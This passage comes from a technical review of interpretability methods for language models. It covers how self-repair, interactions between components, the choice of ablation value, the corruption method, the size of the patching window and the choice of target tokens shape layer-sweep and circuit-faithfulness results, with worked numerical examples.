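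When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and also held the backup heads at their ordinary outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This is good evidence that the backup heads cause part of the recovery. But the backup heads' direct contribution had risen by 1.11, and the further loss is only about half of that, so other components probably compensated for the freeze.

Because sentences about who gave what to whom are a narrow test, Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens, in GPT-2, Pythia and the first Llama model. For many late-layer heads, later components made up for part of the loss on the tokens where the head had its largest direct effects. The amount varied greatly from token to token, from hardly any of the loss to more than all of it. When it was more than all of it, removing a helpful head raised the score of the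 right token. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect on a token was almost no help in predicting what the ablation would do there. A researcher therefore can't correct a layer curve by assuming that the model restores a fixed share, such as 70%, of every loss.

These models are old and mostly small. Gong and colleagues also looked for backups in eight models outside the GPT-2 family, among the heads that continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the last time. In all eight, the heads their method picked completed the known circuit better than random heads did. In a tougher comparison, against each model's next most typical heads of this kind, the picked heads did better in only five models. Backups probably exist in newer models too, but GPT-2 small remains the clearest case.

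### MLP blocks subtract less when there is less to subtract

Rushing and Nanda explain the second mechanism with an example. An early component P adds 1 to the logit of the right token. A later component N responds to P's output by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. If a researcher ablates P, N has nothing to respond to and subtracts nothing. The logit falls by only 0.3, although P's direct effect was 1, so the self-repair is 0.7. McGrath and colleagues call the subtraction erasure, and its loss after an ablation is known as anti-erasure.

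In the models that Rushing and Nanda examined, a small number of neurons did much of the repair. When they ablated one late head in Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron among the 11,008 in the last MLP block made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. In Pythia-160M, such neurons typically lowered the correct token's logit in the ordinary run and lowered it less after the ablation. The neurons varied by prompt, and none was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions, so the few large changes do not add up to the total.

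A small ablation effect means something different with erasure than with backup. In the erasure example, P raises the logit by a net 0.3 in every ordinary run, so the ablation effect of 0.3 is accurate and the direct effect of 1 is misleading. With a backup head, the ablation effect measures what the model loses without the name movers, which is much less than they contribute when they are present.

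Newer models show erasure on ordinary text, without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, a layer's output tended to point against the previous layer's, with cosine similarities typically between −0.15 and −0.3. Layers further apart showed no opposition on average. The pattern was clearest in the first two-thirds of each model. OLMo 7B, which has public training checkpoints, learned the pattern during training. It was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear after 21%.

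Patrawala and colleagues then changed how much of one layer's output the next layer received, from nothing to twice the usual amount. As they increased the output, the next layer opposed it more strongly, roughly in proportion. When they removed it, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output, partly replacing it. This replacement was strongest in early layers, and they caution that it may have a separate cause.

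According to the formula in the previous section, a change δ becomes (I + F)·δ after the next layer, where F is that layer's response. In layer pairs with clear opposition, many of the main directions in the first layer's output had a response close to −1, so F·δ ≈ −δ and the two terms cancel. Removing the first layer therefore changes almost nothing along those directions one layer later. Other directions had a response of about +0.5, so changes along them were amplified. Patrawala and colleagues measured directions in the stream, not the model's answers, so we don't know how large a logit change this mechanism hides. It also can't be the full explanation, because they did not find the pattern in GPT-2, where self-repair is well documented.

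### A response that was there before the ablation

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested whether a "backup" component switches on when an earlier one fails, as the word suggests, or, more simply, responds to the earlier component's signal all the time. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Each model judged pairs of statements that differed only in one fact, right in one statement and wrong in the other. One or two MLP neurons per model, which they call the core, accounted for 53 to 57% of the preference for the right verdict.

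They moved the value of the core in steps from its value on one statement to its value on the other. At each step they measured how much various later directions, mostly single neurons, contributed to the right verdict. If a direction only switches on after a loss, its contribution should stay flat at first and then climb. Instead they found something close to a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

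Here λ is 1 in the ordinary run, −1 at the value from the opposite statement and 0 halfway between the two. The intercept, own, is the part that doesn't depend on the core. A negative slope γ means the direction contributes more as the signal from the core gets weaker.

Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contribution at two further values with a median error of 9% of the response range. In these models, the ablation seems to remove an effect that was already opposing the core.

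Ahmad and colleagues present this as the single explanation of self-repair, which goes further than their evidence. They studied one task and picked directions whose weights were linked to words for truth and falsehood, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for other directions. They acknowledge that other smooth curves could also fit the points. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, which is encouraging, but the other three did not.

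On the same scale, zero ablation may not remove a signal at all. Suppose a core neuron has a value of 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so the neutral value is 2. Setting the neuron to 0 then gives the model a signal for "false" twice as strong as the false statement does. This pushes the model strongly away from the correct verdict on the true statement, but toward it on the false one. If a researcher averages over both kinds of statement, the two effects partly cancel, and an important neuron can look unimportant even without self-repair.

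### The final normalisation scales up what is left

Removing a head in the last layer can change the logits less than the head's own contribution would suggest, even though there are no later blocks to compensate. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by its size. If an ablation makes the stream smaller, the model divides by a smaller number, so all the remaining contributions grow and can offset part of the loss.

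Let r be the final stream in the ordinary run, S the divisor, and w the direction in the stream that raises the logit of the right token, with the learned scaling factors included. Then

logit = (r · w) / S

An ablation in the last layer changes the stream to r + Δ and the divisor to S′. The direct effect uses the old divisor, so ΔDE = (Δ · w) / S. The new logit is

(r · w + Δ · w) / S′ = (S/S′) · (logit + ΔDE)

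Subtracting the old logit gives the formula that Rushing and Nanda derive:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE

Suppose the logit is 15, S/S′ is 1.02 and removing the head directly lowers the logit by 0.5. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. A 2% change in the size of the stream offsets more than half of the direct effect because it rescales the entire logit, not just one head's contribution. At a ratio of 1.035, the first term outweighs the second, and removing the helpful head slightly raises the logit. Rushing and Nanda saw such increases when they zero-ablated a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only the normalisation could have caused them.

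The divisor usually shrinks because components tend to write in similar directions. Removing a head whose output points the same way as the stream makes the stream shorter, and a replacement taken from unrelated text rarely restores the length. On the 2% of tokens where one Pythia-160M head had its largest direct effect, the divisor shrank (S/S′ > 1) for 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation.

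Much of this repair disappears if the researcher measures a logit difference. Suppose "Rome" has a logit of 15 and "Paris" one of 12, and the ablated head contributed only to "Rome". The normalisation scales up both logits, so it restores much less of the lead "Rome" has over "Paris" than of the "Rome" logit itself. The difference changes by 0.02 × 3 − 0.51 = −0.45, close to the direct effect of −0.5.

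Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair in their models. They call the figure directional, which is reasonable because they measured the repair as a share of the head's direct effect, used only the tokens where that effect was largest, and capped each token's share at 0 and 100%. They also note that the average could be 30% if normalisation outweighed the head's direct effect in about 30% of cases and did little in the rest.

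Normalisation mattered much less in the newer models that Ahmad and colleagues tested, where it explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. They replaced a neuron's value with another natural one instead of deleting a whole head, which doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream. So the two results are compatible, and the share due to normalisation probably depends on the intervention as much as on the model.

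### Why models repair themselves

The cause of self-repair is not settled. An early suggestion was that it comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards spare capacity. But the model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout and still repaired itself. They speculate that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would reward spare capacity in the same way, but they did not test this.

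Rushing and Nanda prefer the idea that the stream holds a draft of the prediction and each layer reduces the remaining error. A later head that can do a task would then do it whenever no earlier head had. In support of this, they found that the backup name movers in GPT-2 small begin to copy names when given the stream that the name movers ordinarily read. But they saw little sign of repair in some heads that do basic jobs, such as attending to the previous token. Some of what looks like repair may also be an accident of putting the model into a state it would never reach on natural text. The effect of normalisation seems to be one such accident.

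### Single ablations can miss a cause or count it twice

Self-repair is one way in which the effect of an ablation depends on what else is present. A more general measure of this dependence is the interaction term. Let D(A) be the drop in the logit difference when a researcher ablates component A, and D(A, B) the drop when the researcher ablates both A and B. Then

I(A, B) = D(A, B) − D(A) − D(B)

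Suppose A and B together raise the logit difference by 4. They could do so in several ways:

| Arrangement | Ablate A | Ablate B | Ablate both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Either one is enough (OR) | 0 | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| Both are needed (AND) | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |

In the OR case, ablating either component alone changes nothing, although the two together produce the whole effect. In the AND case, the single-ablation effects add up to 8, twice what the pair contributes. The two toy networks from the first section fall between these extremes. In network B, the drop is 1 from ablating layer 1, 3 from ablating layer 2 and 5 from ablating both, so the interaction is +1. In network A, the drops are 5, 3 and 5, so the interaction is −3.

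The effects measured in a layer sweep therefore need not add up to a meaningful total. If the curve stays near zero through the middle of a model, the layers there may do nothing, or they may be able to replace one another. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found that ablating the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Testing pairs helps, but it isn't always enough. If any one of three components can supply the answer, ablating one or two of them has no effect, and only ablating all three causes a drop. The pairwise interactions are then all zero, and the entire effect is a three-way interaction. In general, the drop from ablating a set is the sum of the single effects plus the interactions of every pair, triple and larger group in the set. A model with 80 layers has 3,160 pairs of layers but about 10²⁴ possible sets,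 which is too many to test.

Gong and colleagues avoid most of this work when they already know one part of the mechanism. They remove the known part, S, and measure how much more another component, u, matters than it did in the intact model. If D(u) is the drop from removing u alone and D(u | S) is the further drop from removing u after S, the increase D(u | S) − D(u) equals the sum of the interactions of every order between u and the members of S. In the example with three components, if S contains two of them, removing the third causes no drop in the intact model but a drop of 4 after S is removed, so a single comparison is enough to detect the three-way interaction.

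When they ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by this increase, using a measure of change over the whole output distribution, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. With the best ranking based only on the intact model, this happened 67% of the time. They also prove that no score based only on single-component measurements of the intact model can identify backups in general, because an entirely inactive backup and a component that does nothing can look the same in all of those measurements.

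### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers faced the same problem long before language models. Most interventions rest on a counterfactual idea of cause, in which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that this idea leads interpretability researchers to systematically miss some causes.

In his main example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The bottle would still break without one of the rocks, so by the simple test neither rock was a cause. This situation, called overdetermination, could arise in a network when two neurons feed a third whose output levels off, so that each adds little once the other is active.

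Preemption is when one cause acts before a backup that would have had the same effect, as when Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's would have. Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, and says that simple ablations find the first cause but not the backup. This holds when the backup compensates only partly, as with the name movers, whose removal caused a drop of 0.28 logits. If the backup compensates fully, ablating the first cause doesn't change the output, so simple ablations miss both causes.

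He also points out that one event can depend on a second, and the second on a third, without the first depending on the third. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who survives by ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Complete erasure has the same structure. A later layer responds strongly to what an early layer writes, and that response matters for the answer. Removing the early layer changes nothing, though, because it also removes what the later layer was responding to.

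Mueller recommends activating components where they are normally inactive as well as ablating them where they are active, for the same reason that researchers patch in both directions. Testing every combination of components would solve the problem completely, but it would take far too much computation in a whole model. Mueller acknowledges that his argument is limited because researchers had yet to demonstrate true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components favour the same answer, their effects often add, so each effect can be detected individually.

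### Every subset of twelve neurons

A researcher can test every combination in a small enough group. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) chose groups of 12 MLP neurons and measured all 4,096 subsets of each. His main experiment used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King, where the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar. He took the neurons' values from a run on the simpler question of who the main character is and patched them into the run on the full question.

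Patching all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer on 10 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B. Patching random neurons never did. The full group was seldom necessary. On the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma, and on some other questions a single neuron was enough. Two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer on 3 of the 10 questions where the full group worked in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

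The neurons' effects on the logits mostly add up, even though two separate groups are each enough on their own, which resembles the case of Suzy and Billy. A model that sums the effects of single neurons and scales the total by a constant explained 84 to 90% of the variation between subsets. The constant was about 0.8, so the neurons' combined effect was somewhat smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs had an interaction above Yavuz's threshold.

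Groups of neurons can be interchangeable even when their effects simply add up, because the answer changes only when the total passes a threshold. In a made-up example, each of 12 neurons lowers the lead of "Scar" over "Simba" by 0.6 logits, regardless of the others. If the lead is 3, any six neurons are enough to change the answer, so either half of the group can do it and the neurons look interchangeable. If the lead is 7, all 12 are needed, so each neuron looks indispensable even though its effect on the logits is the same as before.

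The data fit this account. Separate groups existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the model's original lead was below 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 questions with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the comparison is exploratory.

The study is weaker evidence against hidden redundancy in general. Yavuz selected neurons whose individual effects were measured or estimated to be large, so a neuron in a pure OR arrangement was unlikely to be selected. Numerical error in the main experiment reached half a logit in some runs, enough to hide small interactions. He changed only the last token position, and the models had at most 1.7 billion parameters.

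In a second experiment, on Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 neurons to zero cut the lead of the right answer on questions about capital cities by 27%. Replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same on every question. The model depended on these neurons having roughly their usual values, but there was no sign that they carried information about a particular city.

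### Tests that expose compensation

A researcher can test for self-repair by freezing all later components and comparing the resulting direct effect with the total effect. Rushing and Nanda divide the difference into the change in the direct effect of each later head and each later MLP block, and a remainder that they attribute to normalisation. Freezing only a few components, as Gong and colleagues did with the backup heads, tests whether those components do the repair.

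Freezing components puts the model in an inconsistent state, because their outputs were computed from an input they no longer receive. In the erasure example, N still subtracts 0.7 after P is removed, so the frozen run loses a full logit, although P's net contribution was only 0.3. Freezing is therefore good for detecting a response to the ablation but can exaggerate how much the ablated component matters.

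Freezing just the normalisation divisor is milder, leaving the vector that reaches the unembedding with a slightly unusual length, about 2% too short in the worked example. When Gong and colleagues did this throughout GPT-2 small, the backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance, while the apparent increase in other heads largely disappeared. The backup heads were easier to identify without the background noise that rescaling had added.

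Ablating several layers or heads together is the only one of these tests that can show an OR arrangement directly, but each further ablation takes the model further from any state it reaches on natural text. A large joint effect may therefore mean that the model has broken down rather than that the components backed each other up. Gong and colleagues checked for this by removing 16 other sets of three heads, chosen from 5,000 random sets to match the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the change in output. Removing these sets did not reveal the known backups, which ranked slightly below chance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) used size-matched controls in a vision model and similarly found that compensation depended on what the removed blocks had computed.

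Partial ablation keeps the model closer to its ordinary states than removing a layer's whole output does. A researcher can scale the output to 90% or 75% of its usual size, or move it part of the way towards its value on a matched prompt, and record how each later component responds. A steady response from the smallest step onwards suggests a component that was already offsetting the layer's output, while a sudden response suggests one that switches on. But small steps can miss an OR arrangement, where a backup responds only when the whole signal is gone.

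## How much of a layer curve comes from the experimenter's choices?

Self-repair is a property of the model, but much of a layer curve's shape comes from choices the researcher makes before running the experiment. These include what value replaces a layer's output, how to corrupt the prompt, how many layers to change at once, which token positions to change, and which tokens to score the model on. Any of these choices can move or flatten a peak, and some can reverse the sign of an effect.

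### The value that replaces the output

A layer's output on a text x can be split into its average over many texts, μ, and a deviation from that average. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) sets out for attention heads, zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Resample ablation swaps one text's deviation for another's. If V is the average squared length of the deviation, the average squared size of the disturbance is

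- zero ablation: ‖μ‖² + V
- mean ablation: V
- resample ablation: 2V

These differences are enough to reverse the order of two layers. Suppose layer P has a large constant output that varies little between texts, and layer Q has a small constant output that varies a lot:

| | Length of μ | V | Disturbance, zero | Disturbance, mean | Disturbance, resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer P | 10 | 4 | 10.2 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
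| Layer Q | 1 | 25 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 7.1 |

Zero ablation disturbs the stream twice as much at P as at Q, and mean ablation less than half as much.

Real models differ in how much this matters. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) disabled the 1% of units most involved in various grammatical phenomena, once with zeros and once with average values. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose average activations are close to zero, the accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or more. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where many averages are well away from zero. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found little difference in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the five heads that mattered most for grade-school maths cut performance by about 41% with zeros and 36% with averages,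 and the results varied by 6 or 7 points between random samples of questions. So the choice between zero and mean ablation may matter less in many newer models than it did in GPT-2. The choice between zero and resample ablation can still determine whether there is any effect, as it did for Yavuz's neurons for capital cities.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that all three methods mix two kinds of damage. Replacing an output deletes information about the text, which is what the researcher wants to measure. But the replacement can also mislead later layers, either by pointing to a different text or by contradicting the rest of the stream. They call this second kind of damage spoofing. To reduce it, they replace the output with the constant a* that does the least damage on average:

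a* = the value of a that minimises E[loss(model with a in place of the output, intact model)]

By definition, no other constant can do less damage. A value drawn at random without regard to the text can't do less either, because its average damage is an average over constants. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

They tested this in GPT-2 small on sentences about who gave what to whom. For the median head or MLP block, the effect of optimal ablation was 11.1% of the zero-ablation effect, 33.0% of the mean-ablation effect and 17.7% of the resample-ablation effect. Most of a typical component's apparent importance therefore came from the replacement. Judging by the last two figures, resampling does nearly twice as much damage as mean ablation, which is roughly what we would expect from the factor of 2 above if damage grew with the squared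 disturbance.

The ranking of components also changed. Li and Janson's reference ranking used values from a matched prompt with other names, and the rank correlation with it was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.590 for zero ablation. But optimal ablation needs a separate optimisation for every component, and even the best constant may slightly distort what later layers compute. It also measures how well the rest of the model could do without the information, which isn't the same as what happens when the layer fails.

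### Noise or another landmark

In activation patching, the researcher chooses how to corrupt the prompt before restoring parts of it. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two common methods. One adds noise to the key tokens, as Meng and colleagues did, and the other replaces them with similar tokens, as in the Louvre and Colosseum prompts. The comparison used small models that are now old, but it is still the most direct one.

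For factual recall, they used 145 pairs of prompts and GPT-2 XL, the model that Meng and colleagues had studied. They restored the outputs of five adjacent MLP blocks at the subject's last token. The curve had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with token replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement.

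Zhang and Nanda's explanation is that noise puts the model into states it never reaches on natural text, and so breaks more than the information in question. They found some evidence for this in GPT-2 small. On ordinary sentences, the name movers put 58% of their attention on the right name. After noise, they put 26% on one name and 21% on the other. After token replacement, they attended as strongly as before, but to the wrong name. Restoring the heads that keep the name movers from attending to the wrong name brought back the entire logit difference after token replacement, but only about half of it after noise. Noise also made one early head look harmful, although that head helps with the task on ordinary prompts.

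On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the peak was up to four times as sharp with token replacement as with noise. On multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same result. Since noise doesn't always exaggerate peaks, researchers can't correct older curves by discounting them by a fixed amount.

Li and Janson redrew the curves for GPT-2 XL with a third kind of corruption, in which an optimised constant replaces the subject's embeddings. They measured the share of the lost probability that returned when they restored five adjacent attention blocks at the last token of the prompt. With noise, the share peaked at 20.2% and averaged 7.0% for windows centred on layers 15 to 23. With the constant, it reached 42.6% for layers 30 to 34 and averaged 1.7% for the same middle windows. The constant thus produced a narrower, taller curve than noise did for the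 same model and facts. A sharper curve isn't necessarily more accurate, but the low values in the middle are hard to explain if those layers do contribute.

### One layer or several at once

When researchers change several adjacent layers together, as Meng and colleagues did, the curve still has one point per layer, like an ordinary layer sweep, but each point shows the effect of changing a whole window of layers. In this invented example, the window covers three layers. In case 1, layers 11 and 13 each add 2 to the logit difference. In case 2, changing both layers adds 4, but changing either one alone adds nothing.

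| Layer at the centre | Case 1, one layer | Case 1, window | Case 2, one layer | Case 2, window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 13 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In both cases the window puts the peak at layer 12, a layer that does nothing. In case 1 the peak comes only from adding up the effects of neighbouring layers, but in case 2 the window captures a joint effect that no single-layer experiment could detect.

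Zhang and Nanda patched windows of adjacent MLP layers together in GPT-2 XL and compared the results with the sum of the single-layer effects. When they corrupted the input with noise and measured probability, as Meng and colleagues originally did, the peak from joint patching was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the peak from summing for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, respectively. With other settings, the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher. Patching single layers produced only a weak peak, at layer 15.

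They suggest two reasons. The first is that when a researcher restores only layer 15, layer 16 still receives a mostly corrupted stream and writes a corrupted output, which restoring both layers prevents. The second is that the layers may carry out a step together that none can do alone, as in case 2. Measuring effects in probability adds a third reason, since several small rises in a logit can together raise a low probability by more than the sum of their separate effects. This can't be the only reason, because the excess also appeared with logit differences.

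Restoring a window of layers is therefore a reasonable way to look for joint effects, but the peak doesn't identify a single layer. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers. That may be enough with a better corruption method. In Li and Janson's version, restoring attention layer 30, 32 or 34 alone recovered more than 8% of the lost probability, much more than any other single layer.

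### Which token matters

Meng and colleagues concluded that the last token of the subject is where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. Zhang and Nanda patched windows of five MLP blocks at every token position, added up the effects over all layers, and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Measured in probability | Measured as logit difference |
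|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With token replacement and probability as the measure, the last token looks more than four times as important as the middle ones. With token replacement and a logit difference, it looks only slightly more important, and with noise and a logit difference, it looks less important. Each row uses the same interventions, so the differences between columns must come from the output measure.

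Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. In experiments on GPT-2 small with token replacement, the right name had a probability of only 3% on the corrupted prompt, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 3 percentage points. Measuring probability revealed only one of two known harmful heads, while measuring the logit difference revealed both.

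The number of token positions patched also affects the layer curve. *CRAFT* (2026), a study of medical models that read images and text, copied states within a window of tokens around the answer. The layer curves from a window of eight tokens agreed best with those from other window sizes. Some settings gave smoother curves, which *CRAFT* attributes mainly to patching too much, not to better localisation.

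### Scores for whole circuits

A circuit is a set of components and connections that is thought to carry out a task. To test one, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's performance remains, a quantity called faithfulness. The test uses the same interventions as a layer sweep but gives a single number, so it is easy to see how much the result depends on the experimenter's choices.

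In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the best-known circuit, the one for the sentences about names in GPT-2 small. In the original test, the circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit the same but varied the ablation method. Ablating connections instead of whole components raised the score. Replacing activations with resampled values instead of averages lowered it, and so did ablating at all token positions instead of only those outside the circuit. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%.

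Even the order of averaging and dividing changed the result. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.3. Averaging the logit differences before dividing the circuit's by the model's gives 3.3/4.1, or 80%. Dividing first gives 75% and 300%, which average to 188%. In the real data, a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

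How well chosen a circuit looks also depends on the ablation method. Li and Janson searched for better circuits than the one researchers had found by hand. Under other ablation methods, smaller circuits did 84 to 85% less damage than the hand-made one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size did only 29% less. The hand-made circuit had probably looked poor mainly because the components outside it were passing it misleading values. A circuit can also look better than it is. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) validates its circuits with mean ablation but acknowledges that they do not fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing.

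Newer work finds the same fragility in other models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five Pythia models, using common or rare tokens. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept every outgoing connection of the components in a circuit than when they kept only the connections the search had selected. The circuits for common and rare tokens also looked different, but the differences seem to have come from the search rather than from separate mechanisms. Connections found with one kind of token generally worked for the others, and in all but the smallest model a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard varied the data, the intervention and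 several other settings together, and obtained many different circuits for a single task in GPT-2 small.

### An early-layer specialisation for maths that came from spaces

A researcher can choose all of these settings sensibly and still score the model on the wrong tokens. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen, using an experiment in which early layers seemed to be specialised for maths.

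One experiment compared solutions to the GSM8K maths questions with Wikipedia articles. In each model, it disturbed either the first or the last third of the layers by mixing 20% of the average state at the same layer and position into each of those layers' outputs. It then compared the model's top prediction with the token three places ahead of the text the model had read, rather than with the next token.

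The damage D is the loss of accuracy. Maths and prose differ in difficulty, and early and late layers differ in how much any disturbance hurts, so no single value of D would show specialisation. Li and colleagues therefore used a difference of differences:

[D(early, maths) − D(early, prose)] − [D(late, maths) − D(late, prose)]

The first bracket is the extra harm to maths from disturbing early layers, and the second is the same for late layers. A positive result seems to show that early layers matter especially for maths. The result was +0.025, or 2.5 percentage points, in Qwen2.5-7B (95% interval 0.021 to 0.029), and it was also positive in the four other models tested.

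They then split the result by the kind of token the model had to predict:

| Target tokens, Qwen2.5-7B | Result |
|---|---|
| All | +0.025 |
| Whitespace | +0.518 |
| Content words | −0.008 |
| Numbers | −0.018 |
| Function words | −0.026 |
| Punctuation | −0.098 |
| All except whitespace | −0.025 |

The whole positive effect comes from whitespace targets. In "The answer is 9", the tokenizer makes the space before the number a separate token, so a model gets a point for predicting a space. Without these targets, the effect is negative in all three models that Li and colleagues analysed this way.

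The cause was in the late layers. Disturbing them raised accuracy on whitespace in the maths texts from about 2% to between 79% and 95%, depending on the model. An improvement counts as negative damage, and the formula subtracts late-layer damage, so this improvement raises the result. Disturbing the early layers also improved that accuracy, but only slightly, which lowers the result. For whitespace in Qwen, the first bracket is −0.101 and the second is −0.619, so the result is −0.101 + 0.619 = +0.518.

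With its late layers disturbed, Qwen predicted a space at 70% of all positions in the maths texts, compared with 9% before, whatever the right token was. The models had therefore not become better at predicting spaces. On Wikipedia, Qwen's most common prediction became "and". The 20% disturbance has a larger total effect because it is repeated at every layer. Over nine layers, about a third of this model, the part of the state that is specific to the text would shrink to 0.8⁹, or 13%, if nothing replenished it. The remaining state is close to the average for the corpus, so the model predicts a default token, which in the maths texts happens to be the most frequent target.

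Replication didn't expose the error because every model was tested on the same texts. The tokenizers differ, but in all three models whitespace made up 8 to 10% of the maths targets and under 3% of the prose targets. Testing more models makes the result less dependent on the quirks of one model, and testing more texts narrows the interval, but neither removes a bias built into the comparison. The positive result even recurred in base models, in both the easy and the hard half of the maths questions, and after Li and colleagues equalised the size of the disturbance.

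The unequal shares of whitespace explain only part of the result, despite the paper's title. Weighting both corpora by the maths proportions lowers Qwen's result only from 0.025 to 0.021, because whitespace responds very differently in the two corpora and is common enough in maths to outweigh the other tokens. With the Wikipedia proportions, the result is −0.012 in Qwen and about the same in Llama-3.2-3B, but still +0.007 in Gemma-2-2B. Dropping whitespace altogether is a clearer test.

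The striking figures come from predicting three tokens ahead, which is unusual. In a more ordinary experiment, Li and colleagues scored the next token and mixed in the states of another text from the same corpus. Content words gave a small positive result in five models, between 0.009 and 0.015. This result had a different problem, because the intact models already predicted more of the content words in maths than in prose, and a disturbance mostly destroys correct predictions. After adjustment for this difference, the results lay between −0.003 and +0.003, and every interval included zero. The same problem could affect any comparison of accuracy losses between easy and hard texts.

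A researcher who records the target token next to each right or wrong prediction can split the result by token type, and by whether the intact model was right, without running the model again. Comparing how a tokenizer splits the two corpora gives an earlier warning. Li and colleagues used such a comparison to label pairs of corpora as high or low risk, and the outcome matched the label in all nine tests on new pairs. However, they had set the criteria for a match after seeing earlier results, so this success is provisional.

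### Different questions and plain errors

Some of these choices change what the experiment measures. Miller and colleagues give the example of a tiny, hand-built transformer that reports what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation makes this connection look essential because it destroys position information that the model needs. Resample ablation makes it look useless because it replaces that information with an identical copy. Both results are correct, but the second shows only that the connection carries nothing about which characters are in the text.

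The choice of tokens to corrupt also affects which heads patching finds. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the repeated name in the sentences about names, patching missed at least two of the three name movers. When they instead replaced both names at their first mention, nearly every variant of the method found all three, but none found the heads that determine which name the name movers avoid. The first corruption changes which name the model should pick, while the second changes the names themselves. Neither list of heads is more correct, and a researcher who wants the whole mechanism needs both.

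Other choices add effects that have nothing to do with the research question. In a study of landmarks, for example, the results may partly reflect how the model handles noise in its embeddings, or how often a disturbed model happens to predict a space. Using a window of layers is an intermediate case, because the result is informative about the group but misleading about the layer at its centre. Rerunning an experiment with another method that should answer the same question can help expose such errors. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) did this by repeating its main zero-ablation tests with mean ablation.

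A coding mistake is the clearest case of pure error. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines one that is easy to make, in which code meant to set a single head to zero acts after the attention block has mixed its heads together, and so removes a bit of every head. In GPT-2 small, the effects measured with this code had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. The faulty code still produces an effect for each supposed head, so the researcher has to check the code, for example by confirming that ablating one head leaves the outputs of the others in the same layer unchanged.

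## What does a change of a given size in logits or log-probability mean?

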